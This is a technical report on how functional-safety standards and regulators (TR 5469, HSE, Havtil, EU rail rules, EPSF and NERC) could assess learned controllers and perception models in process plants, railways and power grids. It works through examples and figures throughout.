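- Small deviations in the input can change the output, because the model has learned correlations and not causes.

If a trained model performs a function with a SIL, the draft says engineers must develop the model's program code and training algorithm to the usual standard. This is conventional software work and quite feasible. But there is still no agreed method for the trained parameters, where all four problems lie.

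### Outside the safety function, but not without effect on it

TR 5469 adds a second scale, which classifies how a system uses its learned component and shows what a company gains by keeping that component outside the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the learned part | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety-related system in service | A neural network decides when to shut off the steam |
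| B | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system | A tool proposes the pressure at which the trip should act |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Is outside and, because of segregation and control of its behaviour, has no effect on it | A model on a separate computer reports energy use |

At level D, a company can use any class of AI and rely on conventional safety methods, even if the model keeps learning in service. At level C, as at level A, TR 5469 identifies no adequate set of methods for class III AI. Level C also rules out learning in service. A company therefore has a strong incentive to call its controller level D.

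A company will often be wrong to claim level D for a learned controller. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and nearly every optimising controller does one or the other. Putting the controller on its own computer, with no cable to the safety system, stops it from altering the safety logic but not from raising the pressure that the safety system has to deal with. The company could fairly claim level D if a checker with a proven model kept the controller so far from the limits that demands could not increase, but it would have to show that for the plant, and a network diagram would not be enough.

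Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer-based systems, makes a more basic objection in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), arguing that the architecture in TR 5469 does not fit controllers at all. He reads the report as describing a learned model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. A learned controller has no such division. It takes in sensor data and sends commands to actuators, and a wrong command can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that any safety function has to sit between the controller and the actuators, and that standards have not adequately addressed the safety of adaptive controllers, which continue to adjust themselves in use.

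Part of this criticism no longer applies. The passage Ladkin quotes refers to an algorithm and a model, but the text India adopted refers to a model and its parameters, and locates the knowledge in the parameters. That describes a trained valve controller quite well. TR 5469 also contains a design that puts the protection where Ladkin wants it, in a conventional safety function that limits the output of an "intelligent control" unit.

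The point about adaptive controllers is valid. TR 5469 warns that systems that learn in service can drift from their specification and are hard to validate, and it restricts them to level D, but it gives little help to anyone who needs one at level C. But Ladkin's placement of the protection is too narrow for a process plant. His main examples are aircraft and road vehicles, where the controller and the protection have to share the same brakes or control surfaces. A column can have a second valve in the steam line that works whether or not the controller's commands pass through a checker.

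TR 5469 is non-binding guidance, but Ladkin notes that courts and other bodies treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. A company that ignores it may therefore have to explain why after an accident.

### What HSE and Havtil ask of operators

In Britain the operating company chooses the layers of protection, as part of its duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's inspectors use IEC 61511 as a benchmark of good practice for protection systems, and a company that takes a different approach should be able to show that the result is at least as safe.

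IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's professional body for electrical engineers, explains why this is harder for learned software. Companies normally demonstrate safety by following standards. AI methods are very different from those the standards recommend, so a company has to make an alternative argument, from first principles if necessary. The guidance recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real. A former HSE inspector contributed to it, but it is not HSE policy.

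Keeping the controller outside the safety function spares a company most of that work. The trip follows IEC 61511, and the inspector can judge it as usual. The company must still support its claim about demands on the trip and answer smaller questions, such as whether the relief valve is still large enough. It can't do either well if it installed the learned controller without revisiting the hazard study.

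Havtil, the Norwegian authority for safety in the offshore petroleum industry, enforces regulations that require an installation's process safety system and emergency shutdown system each to be able to work independently of other systems. Where a company needs several barriers against an accident, they must be sufficiently independent of one another. The company decides how to meet these requirements, and Havtil supervises. A learned controller that could overrule the shutdown system would break these rules, however accurate it was. A controller that only caused more shutdowns might not break them, but the company would have to address the extra shutdowns under its general duty to control risk.

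Both regimes rely on the hazard study, in which engineers list what could go wrong and estimate how often. Cognitive offloading, where people let a tool do some of their thinking, could therefore weaken the protection. HSE is studying this effect in its ThinkSHARP project. If an engineer accepts a tool's estimate of 0.1 demands a year when the true figure is 1, every layer of protection will be designed for a tenth of the true demand rate. Separate valves and sensors would not correct that mistake, because engineers make the estimate before the equipment is bought.

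### Where separation fails

The calculation *D* × *P* assumes that the cause of a demand does not affect whether the protection works. A shared sensor breaks this assumption. Suppose the controller and the trip both read one pressure transmitter, and it drifts until it shows 5 bar when the true pressure is 9 bar. The low reading causes the controller to add steam and prevents the trip from acting.

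Even a small share of such cases dominates the total. Take the plant with 0.1 demands a year and a trip that fails on 1 in 200, and suppose a shared transmitter causes 5 per cent of demands. In those the trip always fails. The accident rate becomes

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 × (1/200) ≈ 0.0055 per year

That is eleven times the rate with separate transmitters, about the same increase as the tenfold rise in demands causes. IEC 61511 discourages this kind of sharing. If a device's failure could both cause the demand and disable the protection, the company may share the device only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

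Sharing the safety system's transmitters is more tempting with a learned controller, because it can use many more readings than a conventional feedback controller, and those transmitters are often the best on the plant. Copying their readings to the controller through a one-way link prevents it from interfering with the safety system, but a drifting transmitter will still give both a wrong reading. The controller should have its own pressure reading, and the plant should raise an alarm when the two readings differ. Separate transmitters of the same make, calibrated by the same technician on the same day, can also fail together, so adding a second one reduces the risk by less than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would suggest.

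Another difficulty is that a protection system needs a safe state to put the plant in. Shutting off the steam makes a distillation column safe within minutes, but a reactor in which the chemicals release their own heat may need cooling for hours after the feed stops. Power grids are harder still to make safe, because disconnecting equipment to protect it can overload what remains. NASA's modified F-15, one of Ladkin's examples, flew with a neural network meant to keep the aircraft controllable after it lost some of its control surfaces, so switching the network off after such damage would remove it when the pilot most needed it.

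In such cases the back-up has to keep controlling the equipment well enough to avoid an accident. That makes it a safety function in continuous use, so the hourly failure limits apply to it. Sometimes it can meet them, since a conventional controller that only has to keep a reactor cool is much simpler than one that also has to run it profitably. But if the learned controller was installed because no conventional one could do the job, there is no adequate back-up, and the argument from separate protection does not apply.

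A checker can work on a column because engineers can specify how much pressure is too much. Perception is the hardest case because no one can write a comparable formula for whether a camera image contains a person. If a program could reliably verify the learned model's answer, the railway could use that program instead of the model. TR 5469 acknowledges that a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible for highly complex decisions.

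A second neural network is the obvious substitute, and TR 5469 suggests ways to make it differ from the first, such as using another team, other training data or another type of sensor. How much this helps depends on how often both networks miss the same person. Suppose each misses 1 person in 1,000. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 1 in a million. If the second network also misses a tenth of the people the first misses, perhaps because they are crouching in dark clothes at dusk, the pair misses about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times more. To measure this overlap, engineers need many examples of the rare situations that their data lacks.

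Sometimes a simpler device can take over part of the task. A radar doesn't have to distinguish a person from a fallen tree if the train should brake for both. A fence can keep people off the track, and a lower speed can allow a short-range detector to replace a long-range camera. These measures take money or time, and a railway won't keep using a radar for long if it stops the train for every plastic bag. If a railway can't replace the trained model's judgement in one of these ways, the model is part of the safety function, and the company has to provide evidence about the model itself.

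## What a railway safety authority asks for

If a railway company cannot keep a trained model out of the safety function, it must show that the model itself is good enough. In the European Union, Regulation 402/2013 sets out how the company must do so, and EPSF, the French rail safety authority, has described the file it would expect.

### The common safety method

European rail law starts from the rule that a change must not make the railway less safe overall. French engineers call this rule GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"). Regulation 402/2013 turns it into a procedure, the common safety method.

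The company that proposes the change first defines the system, its boundaries and its surroundings. A team with a wide range of expertise then lists every hazard it can reasonably foresee. Some risks are so small that the company can record them and move on. For every other hazard, it has three ways to show that the risk is acceptable:

- It can follow a recognised code of practice, such as a technical standard.
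- It can compare the system with a similar one that has already proved safe enough in the same conditions.
- It can estimate the risk explicitly, by working out how often the hazard would occur and how bad the result would be.

The safety measures that the argument relies on become requirements, and the company must show that the system meets them before accepting the change. If a measure turns out to be inadequate, the company must reassess the risk (Walter and Hegemann, 2024, *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*).

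The regulation sets two design targets for electronic systems whose risk is estimated explicitly. Where a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, typically one that kills several people, the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A company that meets this limit need not reduce that risk further. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or about one in 1,140 years of continuous running. ORR confirms that the version of the regulation Britain kept also includes harmonised targets.

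EPSF points to a clause that lets a company use a less strict target for a hazard if it can demonstrate that the country would maintain its existing level of safety. A trained model that replaces a driver's vision might therefore only have to match the driver's performance, but that performance would have to be known.

### Why trained models usually need an explicit estimate

Companies can often use standards and earlier installations to show that conventional signalling equipment is safe, but they can seldom do this for a trained model. According to EPSF, the French railway safety authority, explicit risk estimation is especially useful for disruptive innovations, which have neither an established code nor a similar system to compare with. Companies increasingly use this method as new technologies arrive.

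In Deutsche Bahn's ARGO project, its long-distance subsidiary, DB Fernverkehr, is developing a robot that drives under high-speed trains and photographs them with five cameras. To analyse the pictures, a model could be trained on what intact parts look like and then score each new picture by how much it differs. Training a model to recognise defects directly would be difficult because nearly all inspection pictures show sound parts.

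Walter and Hegemann, who work for Deutsche Bahn, considered each of the three routes. For the ordinary program code, they chose EN 50716, the railway software standard. It covers signalling and on-board software. ARGO is neither, but they reasoned that a robot that checks safety-relevant parts at fixed mileages is comparable to a sensor on the train. The vendor has to follow the standard, and an independent assessor has to check that it did.

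They found no equivalent for the trained model. With a research institute, they reviewed rulebooks from the car, medical, aviation and rail industries, but each published one covered only some of the topics they needed. Comparison with a similar system did not work either. A Finnish scanner looks for loose bolts and leaks on trains, and a Swiss train uses AI to look for defects in rails, but these systems help inspectors and have not proved reliable enough to replace them. The remaining option was explicit estimation.

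The 2026 revision of EN 50129, the European standard for the safety case of electronic signalling systems, has not made the first route easier. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the British edition of the revision, which CENELEC approved in April 2026. Its list of main changes includes qualification tests, tools and cybersecurity, but not machine learning. For software it refers to EN 50716, which restricts trained models. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the 2018 edition can remain in use until then.

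EN 50129 is also meant to let one railway reuse another's acceptance of a generic product. That will be harder for a trained model that reads signals. Signals differ between countries, so evidence from French lines is of little use in predicting how the model would perform on German ones.

### What goes in the file

EPSF authorises only whole vehicles or fixed installations, so the file has to describe the train before it describes the model. The table applies EPSF's list to a hypothetical regional train with an obstacle-detection camera.

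| Part of the file | What the company must explain | On the regional train |
|---|---|---|
| System description | What goes into the model, what comes out, and what the train does with it | Camera images go in, a label comes out, and fixed rules turn the label into braking or traction |
| Scope of use | Limits on speed, light and weather, and duties for operators and maintainers | Up to 60 km/h, in daylight, without fog or snow, with a clean lens |
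| Architecture | The model's design and why it suits the task | Why the model compares several successive images |
| Training | How training reached good parameter values, and why the data represent the scope of use | Images from every season and every type of line the train will use |
| Validation | Where the test data came from, how they relate to the training data, and why the company chose its measure of accuracy | Images from lines that played no part in training |
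| Hardware | Whether the computer calculates correctly and fast enough | The same type of computer in the tests and on the train |
| Second checking | The company's internal review and the independent assessment | A second engineering team, then the assessor |

The company must also explain how it will notice when the training no longer matches the railway, which is part of controlling later changes.

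Speed belongs in the scope of use because it determines how far ahead the camera must see. A train that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 0.8 metres per second squared, that is about 170 metres from 60 km/h, 690 metres from 120 km/h and 4.3 kilometres from 300 km/h. In a technical report from 2022, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, judged that obstacle detection could work reliably only up to 120 km/h. As a thought experiment, they designed a train controller and assessed it against ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. They concluded that freight trains, metros and trams with this design could be certifiable, but that high-speed passenger trains could not. Their speed limit reflects the sensors of the time, but the braking distances have not changed.

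EPSF wants a guarantee that the train will not run outside the conditions stated in its scope of use, so a person or a device has to recognise, for example, when fog has become too thick. EPSF leaves open whether the trained model could reliably do this itself. Haxthausen and colleagues would use conventional code to switch between full autonomy, slower running, remote control and a driver on board. This makes the switching logic easy to check, but the code still needs a reliable signal that conditions have changed.

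A good test score can mislead an assessor if the validation data is flawed. A model will do better in the test than on the railway if pictures from the test set end up in the training set. Walter and Hegemann identify a related problem with artificial images, which ARGO needs because real breakages are scarce. If the same technique generates both the training and the test images, the model can pass the test by learning that technique's quirks. Walter and Hegemann therefore require different techniques for the two sets. Qualified maintenance staff label the pictures and may mark one as "uncertain" instead of guessing.

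The scope of use also contains too many combinations of conditions to test them all. If ten conditions, such as light, rain and train type, can each take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Walter and Hegemann suggest choosing tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which takes only a few dozen tests in this example. They cite case studies in which many failures came from one condition or from two in combination. Those studies date from 2004 and concerned software faults, so they only weakly support using this method on a neural network. A network may detect a person under any two difficult conditions together and still miss them when a third is added.

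### Which outputs have to be accurate

EPSF's first requirement, R1, requires the company to be able to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each of the model's outputs in a given scope of use. An output is accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time for the train to use it. But EPSF's example of the train that brakes for obstacles but speeds up for smoke shows that not every accuracy level matters to the safety argument.

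Suppose engineers show the model 10,000 images of a person on the track, with these results:

| Label from the model | Images | What the train does |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 9,000 | Brakes |
| Animal, tree or rock | 950 | Brakes |
| No obstacle | 40 | Carries on |
| Smoke | 10 | Speeds up |

The model labels 90 per cent of the 10,000 images correctly, and the train responds dangerously to 50 images. A second model labels 99 per cent correctly but labels the other 100 images "no obstacle", so the train responds dangerously to twice as many. A company that chose its model by overall accuracy would pick the more dangerous one.

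The safety argument therefore needs figures for how reliably the model tells an empty track from an obstacle, which determines the risk of a collision, and how reliably it recognises smoke. Besides the false smoke labels in the table, the model could mistake real smoke for a rock, and the train would stop beside a fire. Confusing a tree with a rock does not affect safety.

EPSF traces wrong outputs to three causes besides faulty hardware. The chosen type of model may be unable to draw the true boundary between, for example, a clear signal and every other signal. The training data may lack some of the situations the train will meet. Training may also settle on parameter values that are better than any close to them but not the best available. EPSF asks, without answering, how a company could prove that its data are representative, whether it must prove that training reached the optimum, and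 how many tests are enough. Boucault and colleagues find a formal proof of accuracy hard to envisage at present. They expect the argument to be partly statistical, which becomes very demanding for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

EPSF's detailed requirements cover only perception models that learned from labelled examples. It left models that take the safety decision themselves for later study, so even a file that fully met R1 would not be a template for a learned controller that decides when to brake. R1 would be hard to extend to such models because it depends on knowing the right output. An image of a person has a correct label, so engineers can count the errors, but a braking command may be safe or dangerous depending on the commands that follow it, and several commands may be equally safe at a given moment.

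EPSF's public documents do not point to a newer version of the note. EPSF calls the French original, *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), a "doctrine" and a first reflection. In March 2026, EPSF and the French state agreed on the authority's goals for the next five years. The agreement, *Contrat d'objectifs & de performance* (2026), promises new doctrines and updates to existing ones, but does not name the one on AI. It also warns that relying too heavily on algorithms in predictive maintenance or traffic management could weaken staff skills and lead to critical errors. EPSF's summary of its work in 2025, *Synthèse* (2026), mentions AI only as a tool for the authority's own use, including a test of whether AI could interpret the European signalling specification.

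### How safe.trAIn built its argument

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to build a complete safety argument for the obstacle detector of a driverless regional train. In the keynote *safe.trAIn*, Siemens engineer Zeller (2025) explains that safety engineers specify a function and its safety integrity level (SIL) regardless of the technology used, while machine-learning engineers supply measurements of a model. The project had to find a way to get from those measurements to a SIL, because no standard contains a generally accepted one. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, also see linking machine learning to railway approval in practice as the new challenge.

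Unlike ARGO, safe.trAIn chose comparison with a reference system, and the reference was the human driver. The detector had to be "overall as good as driver". Because regional trains seldom meet an obstacle, the project measured failures per obstacle instead of per hour. It used recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector finds:

recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed)

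The probability of failure on demand is then 1 − recall. The project set a target of about 1 per cent, based on an earlier study called ATO-Risk and further analysis. A detector that finds 990 of 1,000 obstacles in the test scenarios would meet this target. In the general standard's table for functions that are rarely called on, 1 per cent is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Railways require the interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes, to meet SIL 4.

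A detector can meet this overall target and still miss many obstacles in less common conditions. Suppose the test has 10,000 scenes with an obstacle, 9,700 in daylight and 300 at dusk, and the detector misses 10 in daylight and 90 at dusk. It passes because it has missed exactly 1 per cent overall, although it misses 30 per cent at dusk. EPSF's approach is stricter because, in an explicit demonstration, it checks separately for each hazardous situation that safety has not fallen. The company could limit the train to daylight or show that the detector also meets the target at dusk.

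The safety argument combined five kinds of evidence:

- The development process dealt with a list of 22 known concerns about AI, such as unrepresentative data and wrong labels. Engineers broke each concern down into requirements they could verify.
- The design combined cameras with laser scanners, and trained detectors with conventional ones, so that one could find what another missed.
- Experts looked for signs that the model gave the right answers for the right reasons.
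- Engineers tested the system with real and simulated data.
- Monitors would check the system in service.

Zeller allows strength in one area to compensate for weakness in another. That is reasonable when two kinds of evidence address the same fault, for example when a laser scanner finds a person the camera missed. It is harder to defend when a well-documented development process has to make up for poor test results.

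To check whether the model was detecting obstacles for the right reasons, engineers tested whether its "obstacle" class had learned the concepts of a person on the rails and a vehicle on the rails. It had learned both, but with identical scores, which suggested that the model was responding to a context they shared. A model that relies on context could recognise people in the test pictures but miss one in an unfamiliar setting. The project had no clear guidelines on what score would be good enough, so an assessor could not have used the result to pass or fail the model.

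A monitor for unfamiliar objects correctly picked out a shopping trolley and a signal box that the project had left out of the system's defined operating conditions. It could also mark a known kind of object as unfamiliar if important features were hidden. It needs extra computing power, and it can have trouble telling an unknown object from the background.

By its end, the safe.trAIn project had a target, a structure for the argument and several tools. Zeller presents the 1 per cent as a target, not a rate the detector achieved. The project reported that a railway safety standard for AI perception, clear requirements for assessors, and established tools and processes were still missing. Without clear requirements, two competent assessors could look at the same five kinds of evidence and reach different conclusions.

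### Is 10⁻⁹ fair when nobody has measured the driver?

Drivers have never had to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they would almost certainly not meet it. Suppose a train meets a person or a heavy obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the driver misses 1 per cent of them, as safe.trAIn's target implies. The rate of missed obstacles is

(1 / 10,000) × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is a thousand times the strict target. A machine that missed one obstacle in 1,000 would be ten times better than the driver but would still exceed the 10⁻⁹ target by a factor of 100. Rejecting it for missing the target would leave obstacle detection to the driver, who is less reliable.

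The target for one electronic function is also far below any rate a railway could observe in its accident statistics. EPSF counted 0.24 significant accidents per million train-kilometres in France in 2025, which would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at an average speed of 80 km/h. This figure covers many kinds of accident, so it is a poor measure of driver safety, and a single electronic function should cause only a tiny share of the total.

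The regulation allows a less strict target where existing safety would not fall, so the objection is stronger against an authority that insists on 10⁻⁹ for everything than against the regulation itself. But a company that uses this clause has to show what the existing level of safety is, which is difficult when people do the work.

ARGO plans a shadow experiment in which the robot and a human inspector examine the same trains over a set period and the company compares what each missed. Someone has to establish independently which defects were there. The company also has to decide what to do if the robot misses a crack that the inspector found, but finds a loose part that the inspector missed. Walter and Hegemann consider letting one offset the other, perhaps only between functions with the same SIL, and leave the question to future research. They also report that existing research on human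 error is of limited use for the railway. One of their main sources is a set of theoretical error probabilities from 1993.

A machine with the same average miss rate as a driver can still be more dangerous. One driver's lapse affects one train, but if 200 trains carry the same model and it cannot recognise a new type of barrier, all 200 will miss that barrier until someone corrects the model. Haxthausen and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate attacks on perception, such as shining a light on a switched-off signal. A railway can warn its drivers quickly, but correcting a trained model may require new data, new tests and a new certificate.

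Drivers also notice signs of danger other than obstacles. Haxthausen and colleagues mention the sound of a breaking rail and the unusual movement of a train that takes a set of points too fast. A company that compares a learned controller with a driver only on obstacle detection would overlook the loss of these warnings. The company would have to replace them, for instance with trains that examine the rails by ultrasound, or show that safety does not depend on them.

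A driver's performance is still a better standard for an obstacle detector than the 10⁻⁹ target, if the company compares the two separately for each hazard and asks for a margin to cover errors that a whole fleet would share. The 10⁻⁹ target remains sensible for equipment such as interlocking, where conventional engineering can meet it. To use drivers as the standard, the company first needs a measured error rate for them. ARGO's experiment could provide one for inspectors but not for drivers.

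## How automatic control is accepted on the power grid

A grid operator has no fallback equivalent to stopping a train whose obstacle detector may be wrong, because disconnecting a line or power station to protect it moves the load onto the equipment still running.

Suppose a power station sends 1,200 megawatts to a city over three identical lines. Each normally carries 400 megawatts and can carry up to 550. If one disconnects, the other two have to carry 600 each, which they can't do for long. If one of those overheats and disconnects, the last line has to carry all 1,200 and will soon disconnect too, leaving the city without power even though the protection on every line worked correctly.

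A cascade of power station disconnections can spread faster than any person can respond. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage set off such a cascade, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within a minute of the first large disconnections. Because cascades can spread this fast, engineers let automatic equipment act on the grid long before anyone proposed a learned controller.

### Equipment that already acts alone

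A protection relay watches a line for short circuits and opens a circuit breaker when it detects one, often within a tenth of a second. One common type divides the voltage by the current:

*Z* = *V* / *I*

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so *Z* falls. At 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, *Z* is 200 ohms, and a nearby fault might bring it down to 20. A relay set to trip below 70 ohms easily separates the two cases. But a heavy load at a reduced voltage, say 170,000 volts and 2,500 amps, gives 68 ohms, and the relay will disconnect a line that has no fault. So a rule that an engineer has written and inspected can still have disastrous results. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio tripped this way, and the cascade that followed cut off power to about 50 million people.

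Automatic generation control works more slowly. Each region's control software compares the region's exports with its schedule, and the grid's frequency with its target, and combines the two into one error:

*E* = Δ*P* + *β*Δ*f*

Here Δ*P* is the excess of exports over the schedule, Δ*f* is the excess frequency, and *β* converts frequency into megawatts. If exports are 50 megawatts too low, the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low and *β* is 1,000 megawatts per hertz, the error is −70 megawatts, and the software signals power stations to produce 70 megawatts more. It repeats this every few seconds, and nobody approves the individual signals.

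Owners of relays and generation control must follow NERC's standards for them, but they put the equipment into service themselves. The owner of a remedial action scheme, however, needs someone else's approval first. Such a scheme detects conditions that engineers defined in advance and responds by disconnecting generators or customers, or by rearranging the network. On the three lines to the city, it could disconnect a 150-megawatt generator whenever a line opens while the total flow exceeds 1,100 megawatts. The two remaining lines would then carry 525 megawatts each, and reserves elsewhere would make up the difference.

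This scheme is the nearest precedent on the grid for allowing a learned controller to act. It takes drastic action without human approval, and a mistake could start the kind of cascading failure it is meant to prevent.

### How a remedial action scheme gets permission

The approval procedure took a long time to settle. *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, by Henneberg and Erwin, engineers at two American utilities, reports that FERC found three earlier standards unenforceable. FERC objected that they left blanks for regional bodies to fill in and gave duties to the wrong organisations. FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017) approved the replacement, PRC-012-2, which took effect in January 2021.

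NERC's standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) assigns the review to the reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the high-voltage grid across a wide area. ERCOT has this role in Texas, and PJM has it in all or part of 13 eastern states. NERC chose the coordinator because it can see how schemes in different places might interfere with each other and is less likely than the owner's business partners to have a stake in the result. Outside experts can help with the review but have no vote.

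| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new or functionally changed scheme enters service | Owner | Send the design and studies to the coordinator |
| Within four months, unless both agree on another schedule | Reliability coordinator | Review the scheme and reply in writing |
| Before service | Owner | Resolve every reliability issue and obtain approval |
| Within 120 days of the scheme operating, or failing to operate when expected | Owner | Analyse what happened |
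| Within six months of learning of a deficiency | Owner | Submit a plan to correct it |
| At least every five years | Planning coordinator | Re-evaluate the scheme against the current grid |
| At least every six years, or twelve for schemes of limited impact | Owner | Test that the scheme works |

The regulator approved the procedure, and an industry body approves each scheme. NERC and its regional bodies can later audit whether the owner and the coordinator carried out their duties.

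The owner's file describes the conditions that trigger the scheme, its actions, its logic and settings, the equipment, and the studies behind the design. It must also address the risk that the scheme fails to act when needed or acts when it shouldn't.

The scheme may act when it should not. In the example, it might disconnect the generator while all three lines are working. The owner must show that if a single faulty component causes this, the grid stays stable, failures do not cascade, no equipment exceeds its rating, and voltages stay within limits during and after the disturbance. This is usually easy to show when the scheme disconnects 150 megawatts of generation, and much harder when it disconnects 3,000.

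The scheme may also fail to act when a line opens, but one broken component must not prevent the grid from meeting its performance requirements. The owner can install duplicate equipment, or arrange to disconnect more generation than necessary so that enough still disconnects if one part does not respond. It can also rely on operators to act manually, if they can finish before the overloaded lines reach their time limits.

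Protecting against missed trips can make false trips more likely, and vice versa. Suppose a relay fails to trip a generator on 1 in 100 of the occasions when it should. If either of two independent relays can trip the generator, both fail on only 1 occasion in 10,000, but either could trip it by mistake. If both must agree, false trips become rare, but the scheme fails to trip the generator on about 1 occasion in 50. With three relays and a two-out-of-three vote, it fails on about 3 occasions in 10,000, and a false trip still requires two simultaneous errors. NERC accepts voting as a protection against false operation.

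A coordinator can exempt a scheme from both single-component tests by classing it as "limited impact". The owner has to show that neither a false operation nor a failure to operate could contribute to a cascade, instability or voltage collapse on the bulk system. A scheme that protects one contained area might qualify.

After each operation of a remedial action scheme, the owner asks whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it caused any new one. Few other rules for automatic equipment require an explanation of every action, including successful ones. Owners can meet this requirement because the schemes seldom operate. A controller that adjusts voltages every five minutes would require 288 analyses a day.

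### Which steps a learned scheme could pass

If the owner replaced the fixed rule with a neural network that reads 200 measurements and chooses which of ten generators to disconnect, the drawings, communication links and power supplies would go through the review as usual.

The network could also pass the false-operation test. Ten generators allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of actions. Engineers could simulate every combination under 500 grid conditions, which takes 512,000 runs, and wire in conventional logic to block any combination that breaks a limit. The coordinator would not have to understand how the network selects a combination, because none that it could trigger would endanger the grid in the conditions studied. The same argument supports limiting how far a controller can open a steam valve.

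The owner can't treat the inputs this way, because even if each of the 200 measurements could only be high or low, there would be about 10⁶⁰ combinations. One item on the coordinator's checklist is whether the logic matches the right actions to the right events. An engineer can check this for the scheme on the three lines by reading one sentence, but for the network the owner could offer only test results.

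That makes a failure to act the hardest problem. A second computer running the same model protects against a broken processor but would repeat the model's mistakes. The standard's tests cover component failures, but a model can pick the wrong generator without any component failing. This omission matters less for conventional logic, which the reviewer can check directly. A coordinator that relied only on the listed tests could approve a learned scheme without examining its most likely fault, though the coordinator has the power to ask for anything else it wants.

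A conventional back-up would solve this. If the learned controller has not relieved the overload within a few seconds, the old rule disconnects 150 megawatts. The owner would then have to justify the learned controller by showing that it can relieve the overload by disconnecting less, for example 100 megawatts. That gain is modest, but the owner could make a convincing case for it.

Two later duties fit a trained model badly. Asking whether it "responded as designed" is nearly pointless, because the model always computes whatever its parameters determine. The other three questions can still be answered, because engineers can replay the event in a simulator and compare the model's choice with the alternatives. The rule on changes is stricter. An owner may lower a trigger from 500 to 450 megawatts without a new review, but changing the logic requires one unless the change only corrects an error.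 Retraining changes thousands of parameters at once, and it is hard to see how an owner could classify that as adjusting a trigger. Because each review can take up to four months, the owner would in practice have to keep the model frozen.

An owner trying a learned scheme would do best to start with one of limited impact, where a wrong choice would have only local effects. There seems to be no public record of a coordinator approving a learned scheme, so this recommendation rests on reasoning about how the review would go.

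### Voltage control and the Jiangsu prototype

The precedent does not cover all automatic control. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes automatic generation control and controllers that remotely switch certain voltage-regulating devices that operators would otherwise switch by hand. A North American grid company could therefore use a learned controller to switch those devices without a coordinator's approval, although the company's general duties would still apply.

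Voltage control is where learned systems have come closest to acting on a real grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in China that exchanges data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and computes an action in less than 20 milliseconds. Its task is to keep voltages in range and reduce the energy that lines lose as heat, without overloading any line.

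The training method, soft actor-critic, looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

E[ Σ (*r* + *αH*(π)) ]

where *r* is the score for each step and *H* measures how varied the policy's choices are. The constant *α* sets how much variety is worth. Rewarding variety stops the program from settling too early on the first adequate strategy it finds. The developers trained the system offline in many parallel runs, then updated it periodically with online training, so it was not a frozen model.

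The aim of reducing losses deserves some caution. For a line with resistance *R* that carries power *P* at voltage *V*, the loss is roughly

*R*(*P* / *V*)²

Raising the voltage by 1 per cent cuts losses by about 2 per cent. A controller rewarded for low losses may therefore learn to hold voltages near the top of the permitted range, which leaves less room if they suddenly rise. Designers can counter this by penalising voltages close to the limit, but a reviewer would want to see how large the penalty is.

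The Jiangsu results come from numerical studies on live snapshots of the grid. They show that the system could find effective actions for real operating conditions, but not that its commands went straight to equipment. A prototype connected to an energy management system could equally have been running in shadow or advisory mode. The developers of Grid Mind, a similar system, had larger ambitions. Slides published by FERC (2020) describe it as a tool for turning measurements into decisions in under a second, and eventually as the core of a robot that operates the power system.

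A fast model leaves time for a separate check of its answer, such as a conventional simulation of the proposed action, but its speed is otherwise less important than it sounds. If new data arrives every five minutes, an answer in 20 milliseconds is no more useful than one in two seconds, and neither would stop a cascade that is over within a minute.

### What operators and vendors must already do

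NERC's standards require grid operators to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by examination and must maintain. A model can't hold this certificate. The transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by giving instructions to others, who must normally comply. NERC defines such an instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a model's recommendation becomes an instruction only when a person gives it.

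These rules specify who must be on duty and who is responsible for the area, but they don't require that person to approve every movement of equipment. Automatic generation control would be impossible if they did. The rules therefore don't prevent a company from letting a learned controller operate equipment directly. The company must still keep its certified operators, who remain responsible for the controller's actions, including those they may not have seen.

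Cyber-security standards apply to the software more directly. They govern who can access control systems, how a company records and authorises changes, and how it manages risks from its suppliers. MRO (2026), one of NERC's six regional bodies, lists two final rules that FERC issued in March 2026. One allows secure use of virtualisation, in which several software-defined computers share one machine. The other sets baseline protection for systems whose compromise would have a low impact on the grid. FERC counted 1,673 organisations affected by the low-impact rule, 406 of them small, and estimated a one-time cost of about $34,000 for each small organisation.

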